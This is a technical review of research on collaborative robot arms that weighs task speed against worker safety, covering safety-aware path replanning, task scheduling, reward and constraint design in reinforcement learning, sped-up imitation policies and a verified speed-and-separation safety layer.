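A path planned before the robot moves can become a poor choice as soon as the worker steps aside. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (Tonola, Faroni and colleagues, 2025) describes software that recalculates the path up to five times a second. It starts from several ready-made paths and looks for faster ways to connect them. Calculating slowdowns takes much longer than measuring path length, so the software does it only after finding a complete connection.

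The researchers compared this planner with one that replanned for the shortest path and with a controller that only changed the arm's speed. They used the example cell's values for reaction time, braking, allowance and human speed. In simulation, a mannequin stood near a UR10e for 5, 10 or 20 seconds while the arm tried to cross a shared table. When the mannequin stayed for 20 seconds, the slowdown-aware planner cut the time for the move by about 60%. The shortest-path planner repeatedly chose routes near the mannequin, so the safety system kept the arm almost stationary. This is the same mistake as choosing the direct route in the example cell, and updating the route more often did not correct it.

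The advantage was smaller on the real arm. The researchers had limited the arm to 30% of its top speed, and the person often left before it reached the replanned part of its path. Further simulations at 30% and 60% speed confirmed that the planners perform more alike when the arm is slow.

The new planner's advantage also depends on the safety settings. Tonola and colleagues tested 16 combinations of reaction time, braking rate, allowance and assumed human speed. With the most cautious settings, every path triggered a slowdown, so the new planner did no better than slowing down. With lenient settings, the shortest-path planner also performed well, because the robot could pass close to the mannequin without much delay.

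Loosening a safety setting can change the robot's route as well as its speed. In the example cell, halving the assumed human speed to 0.8 m/s still leaves the detour faster than the direct route. If the assumed human speed is set below about 0.35 m/s, the direct route becomes faster and brings the arm 54 cm closer to the worker. An assessor who rechecks only the speed on the old route would miss this change.

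A planner may also assume a slower human than the safety system does. Faroni and colleagues plan with a human speed of zero. In the example cell, a planner using that value would choose the direct route, and the move would take 2.4 s under a safety system that assumes 1.6 m/s. Planning with the safety system's values would save 0.9 s and keep the arm farther from the person.

### Choosing the order of tasks

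Changing the order of tasks can avoid a slowdown without a detour if the robot works at one end of the bench while the person is at the other. In *Optimized Scheduling and Positioning of Mobile Manipulators in Collaborative Applications*, Cella, Sonnino and colleagues (2025) simulated an arm on a 3 m rail that packed six items while a person followed a fixed schedule. The software searched for the best order and the best rail position for each item. The arm ran at full speed when the person was more than 1.5 m away, ran at half speed between 0.5 and 1 m, and stopped below 0.2 m, with intermediate speeds at the distances between these ranges.

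Packing took 68.1 s when the objective gave equal weight to time and to how freely the arm could move, and 63.7 s when it included only time. The main difference was that the software chose a first item far enough from the person for the arm to run at full speed. With nobody present the job took about 58 s, so the better order removed a little under half of the time that the person's presence had added.

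The simulation gave the software the person's exact position at every moment in advance, which no real cell can do. The software also measured the person's distance only from the places where the arm picked or placed an item, ignoring its path in between, so a good score doesn't guarantee that the arm stayed clear of the person throughout.

*Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts* relies on experience instead of an exact schedule. Its software runs tasks in random combinations and estimates how much each human task delays each simultaneous robot task. If a robot task normally takes 10 s but takes 15 s while the person unpacks a shared box, that pair gets a factor of 1.5. The software applies the factor only to the time the two tasks overlap, then searches for the assignment and order of tasks with the shortest total time.

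Fifteen people tested the method while taking apart a laptop and two remote controls beside a UR10e. Each completed five runs with each of four planners. One planner did not account for the effect of people on the robot, and another prevented neighbouring tasks from running at the same time. The other two used the learned delays, one in a simplified form that takes less computing.

| Planner | Mean total time | Distance readings below 0.4 m |
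|---|---|---|
| Ignores the effect of people | 181.2 s | 15.95% |
| Forbids neighbouring tasks together | 173.5 s | 6.75% |
| Learned delays, simplified | 161.5 s | 0.90% |
| Learned delays, full | 154.6 s | 0.85% |

This is the best measured evidence that saving time can keep a robot away from people. The software had no instruction to increase the distance, yet readings of a person close to the robot almost disappeared. Those that remained were about as common as the camera system's false readings.

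In the same paper's simulations, the fastest plan didn't always keep the most clearance. Under continuously adjusted SSM, the robot came as close as 0.07 m to people with the planner that ignored them. The full version of the new method cut total time by about 18% and kept the robot at least 0.41 m away. The simplified version cut it by only about 13% but kept the robot at least 0.93 m away. Plant managers who value clearance for its own sake would have to add it to the objective or set a minimum, since minimising time alone favours the full version.

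### Learning slowdowns from recorded operation

The scheduler in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration* learns from recordings of the cell at work, because the person writing the task software often doesn't know how the safety system decides to slow the arm. The settings may be hidden in the manufacturer's controller, and a different team may have done the risk assessment.

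The robot first does its tasks in random order. Ten times a second, the software records the positions of the gripper and the centre of the person's body, where each is heading, and the speed scaling. A neural network then learns to predict the average speed scaling over the next 14 s, about the length of one robot task.

Many safety systems use a few fixed speeds, such as 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, so the arm's average speed over 14 s depends on how much of that time it spends at each one. The researchers built this into the network by giving its last hidden layer one unit for each speed. The units' outputs add up to 1, and the final layer turns them into an average. The software finds the number of fixed speeds by grouping the recorded values, without manual input.

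#### The greedy and look-ahead schedulers

The greedy version makes a prediction for every available task and picks the one with the highest expected speed scaling. It considers only the next task.

For each possible first task, the look-ahead version also generates many random sequences of the robot tasks and human destinations that might follow, predicts the speed scaling for each step and averages the results. It has about 4 s to do this while the robot is picking up the next box. The person may have moved by the time the robot acts on the result, so this version used an 18 s prediction window.

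The paper's printed pseudocode for the look-ahead version appears to contain a mistake. It adds the first task's predicted score once, then divides the total by the number of random sequences. With hundreds of sequences, the first task's predicted score would barely affect the result. The measured results are too good for that, so the researchers probably ran different code. Anyone reproducing the method can fix this by adding the first task's score to every sequence.

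#### Simulated and real results

In simulation, an arm placed boxes on two tables while a second robot stood in for the person. The researchers trained the greedy scheduler on the correct safety settings and on two incorrect ones. Standard deviations are in brackets.

| Task selection | Time per task | Mean speed scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, correct safety settings | 17.7 s (2.1) | 0.82 |
| Greedy, trained with three speed levels instead of five | 18.7 s (3.2) | 0.78 |
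| Greedy, trained with distances 20% too large | 19.3 s (2.7) | 0.75 |
| Random | 20.1 s (3.1) | 0.72 |

The greedy scheduler saved 12% compared with random choice, but lost most of that when it had learned the wrong distances. This could easily happen in a plant if an engineer shrinks the safety distances after the scheduler has learned them. A 17% reduction would leave the learned distances 20% too large. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* proposed a reduction of almost exactly 17% for one production cell. After such a change, the scheduler needs retraining on new data, because the outdated distances may otherwise cancel part of the gain.

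In the real test, a UR5e placed small boxes into four larger ones while an operator moved between three work areas. The robot stopped when the operator was closer than 0.6 m, and ran at a quarter speed up to 0.8 m, half speed up to 1.2 m and three-quarter speed up to 1.6 m. The network learned from about 90 minutes of operation. The researchers compared the two schedulers with random choice, filling the boxes in turn, and a "reactive" rule that chose the box farthest from the operator at that moment. In one variant, the operator replaced each large box as soon as it was full, so the robot could always choose any of the four. In the other, the operator replaced them only when all four were full.

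| Task selection | Time per task, boxes replaced at once | Speed scaling | Time per task, boxes replaced together | Speed scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 24.7 s (6.6) | 0.60 | 24.9 s (6.6) | 0.59 |
| In turn | 26.8 s (5.9) | 0.55 | 27.1 s (6.6) | 0.54 |
| Reactive | 24.5 s (4.7) | 0.60 | 25.1 s (5.5) | 0.59 |
| Greedy | 18.6 s (1.7) | 0.74 | 20.2 s (3.9) | 0.68 |
| Look-ahead | 20.3 s (3.6) | 0.72 | 20.7 s (3.9) | 0.66 |

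Compared with random choice, the greedy scheduler saved 25% in the first variant and 19% in the second, while the look-ahead version saved 18% and 17%. The researchers suggest that looking ahead offered little benefit because each choice in this task had little effect on later ones, and that 4 s was often too short to find the best option. Looking ahead did not help even when boxes filled up and left fewer to choose from.

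The reactive rule did no better than random choice, although it was the only one that explicitly maximised distance from the operator. The operator kept moving, so the box that was farthest away when the robot chose it could be close by the time the robot arrived. The learned schedulers could account for where the operator was going because the operator pressed a button at the start of each operation. A production cell would need the same signal, or software that recognised the operation reliably.

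The results for the first variant come from a single run of about 25 minutes per method, with 60 to 80 choices, and those for the second come from 15 runs and 180 choices. The times are for the robot only. According to the paper, the method suits structured work in which people repeat their movements fairly closely.

#### Which network to use

The companion study *On Using Neural Networks to Learn Safety Speed Reduction in Human-Robot Collaboration* compared ways of predicting the speed scaling in the same kind of simulated cell. It tested a classification network, which outputs one of the fixed speeds, a regression network, which predicts a number directly, and two LSTM networks, which are designed for sequences. The table gives the mean squared error in thousandths.

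| Prediction | Classification | Regression | LSTM networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current speed scaling, exact human position | 0.33 | 0.26 | not tested |
| Current, 2 cm position noise | 0.82 | 0.70 | not tested |
| Current, 5 cm position noise | 2.17 | 1.52 | not tested |
| Future speed scaling | 5.44 | 8.92 | 78.6 and 71.9 |

According to the study's text, the classification network predicted the current speed better, but the study's figures show that the regression network was more accurate at every noise level. Classification was better only for the future speed, and the difference is small in practice because the typical errors were about 0.07 and 0.09, well under the 0.25 between neighbouring speed levels. The LSTM networks had typical errors of about 0.27, more than a whole level, which the researchers attribute to too little training data.

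Position noise may matter more than the choice between the two simple networks. A position error of 5 cm raised the mean squared error about sixfold. The effect is probably largest near the boundary between two speeds, where a shift of a few centimetres can change which speed applies.

### Keeping clear or finding weak spots

The learned scheduler earns a high score whenever the safety system lets the arm run fast, usually because the person is far away. It would earn the same score if the arm ran fast because the safety system had failed to detect someone or had reacted too weakly to them.

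In the experiments, the score favoured keeping the gripper away from the centre of the person's body, because the safety system slowed the arm according to that distance alone. Photographs in the paper also show the greedy scheduler sending the arm to areas that the operator wasn't using. The distance readings from the laptop-disassembly test suggest that a similar objective also favours distance from the person.

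The objective maximises average speed scaling rather than minimising task duration, so it favours clearance slightly more than time alone would. Suppose the direct route allowed 1.4 m/s and took 0.86 s, while the detour allowed 1.5 m/s and took 1.0 s. The detour would have the higher speed scaling despite taking longer. A scheduler that used this score would therefore accept some moves that take longer in order to avoid slowdowns.

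However, the distance measure can miss close approaches. The gripper can be far from the middle of someone's body while the robot's elbow is close to their outstretched hand. The safety system in the experiments would not slow the arm in that case, so the scheduler could learn to choose such tasks more often. The objective also doesn't reward a distance of 1.59 m over one of 1.21 m, because both allow three-quarter speed. These risks are inferred from the objective. None of these papers reports a scheduler exploiting such weaknesses, and the experiments didn't test for it.

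Planners that work from a formula can have similar flaws. Faroni and colleagues' planner counts only the arm's speed towards the person. If the example arm passed sideways at 0.94 m, the planner would predict no slowdown and choose the direct route. A sound safety system would still allow for the person stepping into the arm's path, so it would limit the arm to 0.70 m/s. The move would then take 1.7 s instead of the 1.0 s possible on the detour. In this case the flaw wastes time, but it endangers the worker only if the safety system has it too.

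A scheduler trained on recordings of the robot in operation learns the installed safety system's flaws along with its rules. If the sensor fails to detect people behind a tall fixture and the arm keeps running, tasks behind the fixture will look fast in the recordings. The scheduler will then choose those tasks more often, and people may encounter the flaw more often than they did when tasks were chosen at random.

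The scheduler's own data could not show this, because they contain only the positions of the gripper and the centre of the body. A proper check needs the smallest distance between any part of the arm and any part of the person, measured by a sensor that the safety system doesn't use. The log should also include the arm's speed and direction, the speed scaling, the chosen task and any moments when the safety sensor lost track of the person.

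An engineer can then use the period of random tasks to find the usual speed scaling at each distance and direction of motion, and apply that relationship to the distances recorded with the scheduler on. In the first variant of the real test, average speed scaling rose from 0.60 to 0.74. If the new distances alone predict 0.74, the robot ran faster because the scheduler kept it farther from the coworker. If they predict only 0.64, most of the gain came from situations in which the safety system reacted less strongly at the same distance. The engineer should then find which tasks account for the difference, and place a dummy hand or arm where those tasks are done to check whether the robot slows as the safety calculation requires.

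## Rewarding speed when training a motion policy

An engineer judging a policy trained by reinforcement learning has to read the objective and also work out which behaviour earns the most reward, because that behaviour may not be what the designers intended. If the reward penalises time but barely penalises contact, the best-scoring policy may move the arm fast past a coworker's hands.

### How a reward expresses time

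The simplest way to reward speed is to subtract 1 from the reward at every control step until the task is done. At 20 steps a second, the example cell's direct move takes 1.4 s and incurs a total penalty of 28, while the detour takes 1.6 s and incurs 32. A bonus for finishing rewards the policy for completing the task, but on its own it does not reward finishing sooner.

Discounting reduces the bonus the later it arrives. Training multiplies each reward by γ, a number slightly below 1, once for every step before the reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus loses about 1% of its value per step and half of it after 69 steps. Those 69 steps take 3.4 s at 20 steps per second and 1.4 s at 50. An engineer who raises the control rate without changing γ therefore increases the time pressure, even though the reward formula stays the same.

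Discounting can encourage speed more than the reward terms that designers write for that purpose. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated UR3e arm to take small objects from an open hand. The reward function subtracted the distance between gripper and hand, in metres, at each step and added 500 for reaching the object. At distances under a metre, the distance penalty is less than 1 per step, whereas one step of delay reduces the discounted bonus by about 5 at their discount factor (γ) of 0.99.

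Other reward functions give the policy a reward at every step, which grows as the arm nears its target. *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses 1 minus the squared distance to the target. If the distance is in metres, closing the gap from 1 m to 0.5 m raises this reward from 0 to 0.75 per step, but the last 10 cm adds only 0.01. Training therefore favours crossing open space quickly and gives almost no incentive to hurry at the end. This suits delicate placing, but it also encourages speed where the arm may pass a coworker.

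### When a collision ends the episode

Reinforcement learning runs in episodes, each a single attempt at the task. An episode ends when the robot succeeds or runs out of time, and many designers also end it at a collision. With a cost of 1 per step, the discounted cost of T steps is

(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a penalty of 1 per step, an episode that times out after 100 steps accumulates a discounted penalty of about 63, while one that ends in a collision at step 20 accumulates about 18. A policy that hasn't yet learned to finish the task therefore scores better by colliding early than by timing out.

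A collision penalty above about 55 removes this advantage. The threshold is higher than the difference of 45 because the penalty comes later, so discounting shrinks it too.

Another remedy is to let the episode continue after a collision. In the simulated tests of *Distance Field Driven Reinforcement Learning for Reactive and Robust Collision Avoidance* (2026), an arm could touch an obstacle, carry on and still reach its goal. A collision then no longer stops the time penalty from accumulating. But without a separate penalty for contact, the policy is penalised only for the time a collision wastes, so training does little to discourage a glancing blow that barely slows the arm.

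### How large the penalty must be

Even a policy that can finish the task has to choose between a quick route and a safe one. Suppose the direct path takes N steps and ends in a collision with probability p, on average at step k. A detour takes n extra steps and never collides. Finishing earns a bonus B and a collision costs a penalty P. Without discounting, the expected costs are

- direct path: (1 − p)(N − B) + p(k + P)
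- detour: N + n − B

The detour is cheaper when

P + B > n/p + (N − k)

The lost bonus works like part of the penalty. The last term appears because a collision also saves the steps that remained.

In the example cell at 20 steps a second, N is 28 and n is 4. The table assumes no finishing bonus and a collision halfway through, at step 14.

| Collision probability on the direct path | Penalty needed, no discounting | Penalty needed, γ = 0.99 |
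|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54 | 47 |
| 1% | 414 | 352 |
| 0.1% | 4,014 | about 3,400 |

A penalty that looks severe can still permit frequent contact. With a penalty of 1,000 and no discounting, the direct path earns a higher reward as long as its collision probability stays below about 0.4%. Near that limit, an arm that made the move 2,000 times in a shift could hit someone about eight times, and the policy would still be optimal under its reward function.

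Making the penalty very large causes the opposite problem. With the penalty of 3,400 from the last row, standing still until a 100-step time-out scores better than the direct move once the collision risk exceeds about 1.3%. Stopping may be right when a person is in the way, but an untrained arm collides often however it moves, so training can settle on a policy that hardly moves. Rare collisions are also hard to learn from, because at a probability of 0.1%, a thousand episodes on the direct path would contain about one.

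Some designers rely on the ratio between two rewards instead of calculating the penalty. *Towards Adaptive Interaction Strategies for Human Companion Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mobile robot that earns up to 50 for staying near the person it follows and loses 200 when it comes too close to an obstacle, and concludes that the policy strictly puts safety first. That doesn't follow if the robot can earn the full 50 at every step, because four such steps would offset one penalty.

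Training can also simulate the safety system, so that moving close to a person slows the robot, much as closeness lowers the score in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. At 20 steps a second, the direct route and the detour from the earlier SSM comparison would incur time penalties of 48 and 30, so the time penalty alone would favour the detour. This works only if the simulated slowdowns match those in the real cell.

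### Distance and force terms

A collision penalty gives the policy no training signal until the arm hits something. A distance term gives an earlier signal by penalising each step the arm spends close to a person, but a per-step penalty also rewards the policy for moving the arm past the person faster, even though the term is meant to protect them. Suppose the penalty is 2 for each step within a metre of the worker, and 0.6 m of the path lies inside that zone. At 0.5 m/s and 20 steps a second, the arm spends 24 steps in the zone, for a total penalty of 48. At 1.5 m/s, it spends 8 steps there and the total falls to 16.

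Multiplying the encroachment penalty by the arm's speed makes the total the same at every speed. Multiplying it by the square of the speed gives a slower pass a smaller total, but the time penalty still favours a faster one. The weights on the encroachment penalty have to be large enough that the slower pass has the lower combined penalty.

A distance term can also draw the arm closer to the worker. The cost function in *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) penalises distance between robot and person while they work together, and a deliberately opposing term penalises too little distance. The resulting gap depends on the weights of the two terms. Raising the first weight to get more done would move the robot towards the worker.

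When a task requires contact, the reward can include a force term. In Mulkana and colleagues' simulation, contact of up to 50 N earned a reward that grew as the force fell, and contact above 50 N incurred a penalty that grew with the excess. When the policy was rewarded only for reaching the hand, 52% of runs exceeded 50 N. Adding the force term reduced this to 13% without slowing the task.

Doubling the weight on force made the motion overcautious. The best version kept the doubled weight but added a penalty for abrupt changes between steps and a reward for large steps far from the hand. Force exceeded 50 N in 0.2% of its runs, and it was the fastest of the safe versions. The printed formula gives the term for abrupt changes a plus sign, which would reward jerky motion, so a minus sign is probably missing.

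The gain from those two terms suggests that the timing of an arm's fast movement matters as much as its speed. The large-step reward falls to zero as the gripper nears the hand, so the policy gets the most reward by moving fast early.

Even so, the final reward remains positive for a hard blow. By the printed formula, a 10 N touch earns 580 and a 100 N blow earns 400, and contact earns a positive reward up to 300 N, which is above the ISO limit for even brief contact with the hand. Ignoring the smaller terms, the blow would score higher than the touch if the gentle approach took more than about 37 extra steps. The policy learned gentle contact because it took little extra time in this task. With a longer or more awkward approach, the same weights might produce a different policy.

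These results come from simulation, with the hand modelled as a flat plate weighing 0.5 kg. The researchers also ran 360 handovers with 12 people and measured forces below 10 N throughout, but a safety layer limited the arm's energy in those trials, so the trials don't show what the reward achieved on its own.

### Capping expected violations

With constrained training, the designer does not need to guess the right penalty. The designer instead defines one or more scores for unwanted events, such as 1 for every step in collision, and caps the average discounted total of each. The goal of training is then to find the policy with the highest reward among those that stay under the caps. A common method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while the average total is above the cap and falls while it is below.

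Lee and colleagues used constrained training for an Indy7 arm, with four costs of 1 per step:

- the arm's body collides with something
- the tool comes within 2.5 cm of an obstacle when it isn't supposed to touch anything
- the gripper moves faster than 0.5 m/s
- a joint exceeds 80% of its top speed

The 0.5 m/s limit is close to the 0.54 m/s that the example arm could use near a chest that is free to move, but nearly four times its limit for a clamped hand. The penalty is also the same at 0.6 m/s as at 1.5 m/s, so an arm already over the limit can speed up without adding to the penalty and end the violation sooner.

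A cap on the average discounted cost doesn't limit the cost of any single episode. Suppose each step of contact has a cost of 1, the cap is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. The robot could touch someone for one step at the start of 1% of its episodes and still stay within the cap. If the contact came at step 100, it could happen in 2.7% of episodes, because discounting gives later contact less weight. This cost also doesn't measure harm, since a hard blow lasting one step adds less to the total than a light touch lasting ten.

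In Lee and colleagues' system, a precise conventional controller normally moves the arm. The learned policy takes over when a second network's estimate of collision risk passes 0.8. That estimate is a discounted probability, so it can never exceed 0.5 for a collision that has a 50% chance of happening. The learned policy therefore takes over only when a collision is very likely, which is late to respond to a coworker who might or might not reach in.

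Lee and colleagues trained the system entirely in simulation, with random still and moving obstacles standing in for machinery, workpieces and people. They also analysed the real arm's detours around a stationary obstacle. The detours were longer, as they should be, when the software treated the tool as part of the arm's body. This shows that the avoidance carried over to real hardware, but not how the arm would behave around an unpredictable person.

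Mulkana and colleagues compared their fixed reward with two constrained methods over 1,000 simulated episodes.

| Method | Success rate | Time | Mean contact force (standard deviation) | Episodes above 50 N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward with force term | 87% | 0.50 s | 9.9 N (14.7) | 1 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33% | 0.35 s | 6.1 N (44.0) | 7 |
| SAC with a Lagrange multiplier | 56% | 1.08 s | 14.8 N (29.6) | 1 |

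Constrained Policy Optimization had the lowest mean force but also the widest spread and the most violations, so its low average included some very hard blows. The paper's violation rates of 0.2%, 2.4% and 0.2% don't match its counts, but both give the same ranking. The comparison doesn't show that fixed rewards are better in general, because the researchers tuned their own weights in an ablation study and describe no similar tuning for the other two methods.

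### Safety costs for vision-language-action models

Constrained training has had its largest reported effect on vision-language-action models, large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cut the average penalty score for safety violations by 83.58% and raised the success rate by 3.85% compared with FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone.

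The robot performed mobile manipulation tasks in simulated homes, where it had to find an object, pick one up, or do both. Each violation counted as 1 and fell into one of five categories: repeated collisions in tight corners, hitting something the robot had seen but no longer had in view, touching dangerous equipment such as a grill, disturbing a group of fragile objects, and knocking something from a precarious position. None covers touching a person or passing close to one.

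| Training method | Finding: success | Finding: violations per episode | Finding and fetching: success | Finding and fetching: violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 82.2% | 12.4 | 60.5% | 43.4 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 per violation | 75.0% | 4.8 | 45.0% | 18.2 |
| Capped violations | 86.5% | 1.9 | 63.7% | 8.1 |

The fixed penalty reduced violations in these two tasks but also lowered the success rate. In the third task, picking up an object from a fixed position, it didn't reduce violations at all. The researchers tried several other fixed penalties, and none that met the same cap reached the same success rate. This is good evidence for adjusting the penalty during training, but about eight violations per fetching task is still far too many for a shared cell.

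The size of the cap largely determined how many violations remained. Zhang and colleagues set it at 20% of FLaRe's cost, which is a relative target and not a judgement about acceptable harm. When they tried caps of 10%, 20% and 50% on the finding task, the trained policies averaged 1.2, 1.9 and 5.9 violations. Like a planner that minimises time, the policies used most of the margin they were given, between 75% and 96% of what each cap allowed. Tightening the cap from 20% to 10% reduced the success rate from 86.5% to 82.2%.

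The policy also had to encounter hazards during training to learn to avoid them. When the researchers trained it in simple single rooms without the hazardous arrangements, the violation cost was 5.0 instead of 1.9. For a shared cell, this suggests that training needs simulated people who reach in, lean over the fixture and step back unexpectedly, rather than a stationary mannequin.

Zhang and colleagues report that the safer behaviour carried over to five new kinds of violation, identified with the help of GPT-4. The cost of these violations was 11.1 with FLaRe and 0.5 with the safer policy. But the original categories already covered 95 to 100% of the new violations, so this is weak evidence that the policy would avoid a hazard outside those categories, such as a coworker's arm.

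Later methods try to fix the weaknesses of averaged costs. According to *ShieldVLA* (2026), training with soft penalties on expected cost often leaves some violations or makes the robot too cautious. Its method learns to estimate from camera images which situations the robot can still recover from. It maximises reward in those situations and trains only for recovery near their boundary. Across five benchmarks, it reduced safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised the success rate by 0.13. Because the estimate is learned, it can be wrong in situations unlike those in training.

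*SafeDojo* (2026) predicts future safety costs with a model that generates video of each action's outcome, which reduces the need to learn from actual unsafe behaviour. That would be useful in a shared cell, where learning from real collisions could injure people. But the accuracy of the video's contact predictions limits how safe the policy can be.

### Running demonstrated motions faster

Many manipulation policies learn by imitation, without a reward. Engineers record people steering the robot through a task and train the policy to copy them. People steer robots slowly, so the policies are slow too. Several research groups have found ways to run them faster than the demonstrations.

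*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the arm's speed while the policy is running. It slows the arm when the gripper is about to open or close or when the motion is complicated, and speeds it up elsewhere. It also makes successive predictions agree and uses a stiffer controller to keep the arm on its path.

In *DemoSpeedup*, Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) speed up the recordings before training the final policy. They first train a policy on the normal-speed recordings and sample many possible actions from it at each moment. They speed up the recordings less where the samples agree, because they assume the task needs precision there, and more where the samples vary. They tested this with two kinds of policy, Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT) and Diffusion Policy.

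| Test | Speed-up | Success at normal speed | Success when sped up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, five simulated tasks | 1.2 to 4.0 times | 90% | 90% |
| Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues, seven real tasks | 1.8 to 3.3 times | no comparison | 69% |
| Guo and colleagues, ACT, five real tasks | 1.6 to 2.8 times | 48% | 56% |
| Guo and colleagues, Diffusion Policy, five real tasks | 1.6 to 2.1 times | 63% | 71% |

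Faster motion didn't necessarily make the robot less reliable. Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter task involves fewer decisions, so fewer errors build up. Simply running a policy faster worked less well. A policy set to five times normal speed without SAIL's other changes succeeded 49% of the time across the seven real tasks, each tried ten times.

Neither evaluation shows how the speed-up would affect a coworker. *SAIL* measures success, time and smoothness, but not contact force or distance from people, and its real-world tasks, such as stacking cups and folding cloth, did not involve a coworker. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, a person kept placing bags on a conveyor while the robot scanned them and put them in a basket. The robot's time per bag fell from about 13 s to just over 6 s with both kinds of policy, but the researchers measured only success and time.

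Policies with high success rates can still move unsafely, even at normal speed. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) re-scored simulated policies for problems such as excessive contact and disturbed objects. Fifteen tabletop policies that succeeded more than 90% of the time behaved unsafely in 18 to 28% of episodes. In a set of kitchen tasks, 38 to 56% of the successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

A measure that combines speed and success has the same gap. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) maximises throughput, defined as the share of attempts that succeed divided by their average duration. By this measure, a policy that succeeds 80% of the time in 10 s scores higher than one that succeeds 90% of the time in 20 s. Contact with a person affects the score only if it makes the attempt fail or take longer. In a shared cell, the extra failures could also bring the worker closer to the arm, because somebody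 has to reach in and pick up what it dropped.

Both methods tend to add the most speed where the task needs the least precision, such as when the arm carries a part through open space, where a coworker's hands may be. If demonstrators had steered round a colleague sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, Guo and colleagues' method could respond to that variation by speeding up the arm. This is an inference from how the method works, and they did not test it. *RePace* (2026) compares six ways of choosing where to speed up, including these two and its own, and none is based on distance from a person.

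In the earlier spring model, contact force rises in proportion to speed. If the example arm pressed a clamped hand with 140 N at 0.13 m/s, running the same motion 3.2 times as fast would raise the force to about 450 N. The stiffer controller may make this worse in sustained contact. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues blame it for their only result below simple speed-up, a drop in success from 90% to 70% at wiping a board. In a simulated can-moving task, higher speed sometimes made the arm throw the can out of the workspace.

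A working SSM system would prevent much of the danger but also much of the time saving. It would limit the example arm to 0.56 m/s when a worker is one metre away, so a motion demonstrated at 0.5 m/s could run only 12% faster, however much the policy had been sped up.

The slowdown may also cause the policy to fail. If its predicted motion requires 1.5 m/s but the safety system allows only 0.56 m/s, the arm falls behind the predicted positions, the same kind of mismatch that makes simple speed-up unreliable. *TempoVLA* (2026) notes that methods for making these models faster barely address slowing down. It trains a policy on motions at many speeds so that a user or another model can set the pace while the robot works. Such a policy might handle safety slowdowns better.

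## Placing a verified safety layer under a learned policy

A safety layer checks each command before the arm carries it out, so it can rule out contact with a coworker as long as its assumptions hold. Training with a penalty or a cap on average violations can make contact rare but can't rule it out. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) places a layer that enforces speed and separation monitoring (SSM) under a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

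### One short step and a full stop

Five times a second, the policy chooses a target position for the arm's joints. The safety layer runs 250 times a second. In each 4 ms cycle it goes through these steps:

- It plans 4 ms of motion towards the policy's target, followed by a complete stop along the same path.
- It calculates the space the arm would occupy at each moment of that plan, and all the places each part of the person's body could have reached by then.
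- If the two regions never overlap before the arm is at rest, the layer approves the plan and the arm takes the 4 ms step.
- If they overlap at any moment, the arm follows the last stop that the layer approved.

While the arm brakes, the layer keeps testing plans for resuming the motion, so an intervention may slow the arm only briefly. The software simplifies the geometry by enclosing the robot's links and the person's body parts in capsules (cylinders with rounded ends). A check takes about 0.5 ms on a laptop.

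The short cycle lets the robot arm work closer to people. Thumm and Althoff assume that no part of the human body moves faster than 2 m/s, so a hand can travel at most 8 mm in one cycle. If the layer approved each 200 ms action as a whole, it would have to allow for 40 cm of hand movement before braking began, and it would reject many harmless motions.

The check amounts to the separation formula when an arm moves straight at a worker, but it uses the full stopping time and the actual path when the arm crosses in front of them.

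### Why an approved stop is always available

The proof is by induction, starting with the arm at rest. Suppose the arm has an approved stop available at the start of a cycle. If the new plan passes the check, the arm takes one step and the new plan's stop replaces the old one. If the plan fails, the arm follows the old stop. Either way, the arm has an approved stop at the start of the next cycle, and therefore in every later cycle.

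The earlier stopping manoeuvre does not need to be checked again, because the layer has already checked it against everywhere the person could go before the arm came to rest. This argument holds whatever the policy does, even if it is untrained or faulty, but it relies on three assumptions about the cell.

- **The system knows where the person is, within a stated error.** The experiments used motion-capture data. A hand hidden behind a fixture would be outside the guarantee.
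- **The person moves no faster than assumed.** Someone running could reach the arm before it stopped.
- **The arm stops as planned.** If a heavy part made it brake more slowly than the plan assumed, the approved gap would be too small.

The 2022 layer relied on the arm following its planned path exactly. Thumm and colleagues relaxed this requirement in their contact-permitting version, which allows for a known tracking error.

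### Learning with and without the layer

Thumm and Althoff trained one policy with the safety layer and one without it. In simulation, a six-joint arm had up to 20 s to reach a goal while a recorded person walked up to its table and used a wrench. In one test, the goals were random and the person sometimes blocked them. In the other, the direct path to the goal led through the person, so the arm had to go around them or wait.

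| Test | Safety layer | Episodes in which the moving arm hit the person, late in training | Reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random goals | No | about 20% | about 65% |
| Random goals | Yes | none | about 65% |
| Person in the direct path | No | about 25% | never learned to |
| Person in the direct path | Yes | none | learned to go round the person |

With random goals, the layer did not change the number of failures, only how they ended. About 25% of the protected policy's episodes ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way. Another 10% ended in what the paper calls a safe collision, in which the person walked into an arm that had already stopped. The person's movements came from a recording and did not respond to the arm. A real worker would usually see the arm and walk round it, which would prevent the contact but slow the worker down.

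The safety layer made more difference when the person stood in the direct path. Without it, nearly every episode in the first half of training ended in a collision, so the policy got little training data from beyond the person. When the layer stopped the arm, the episode continued and the policy could learn a way round. Later in training, the policy without the layer collided less often but still didn't reach the goal.

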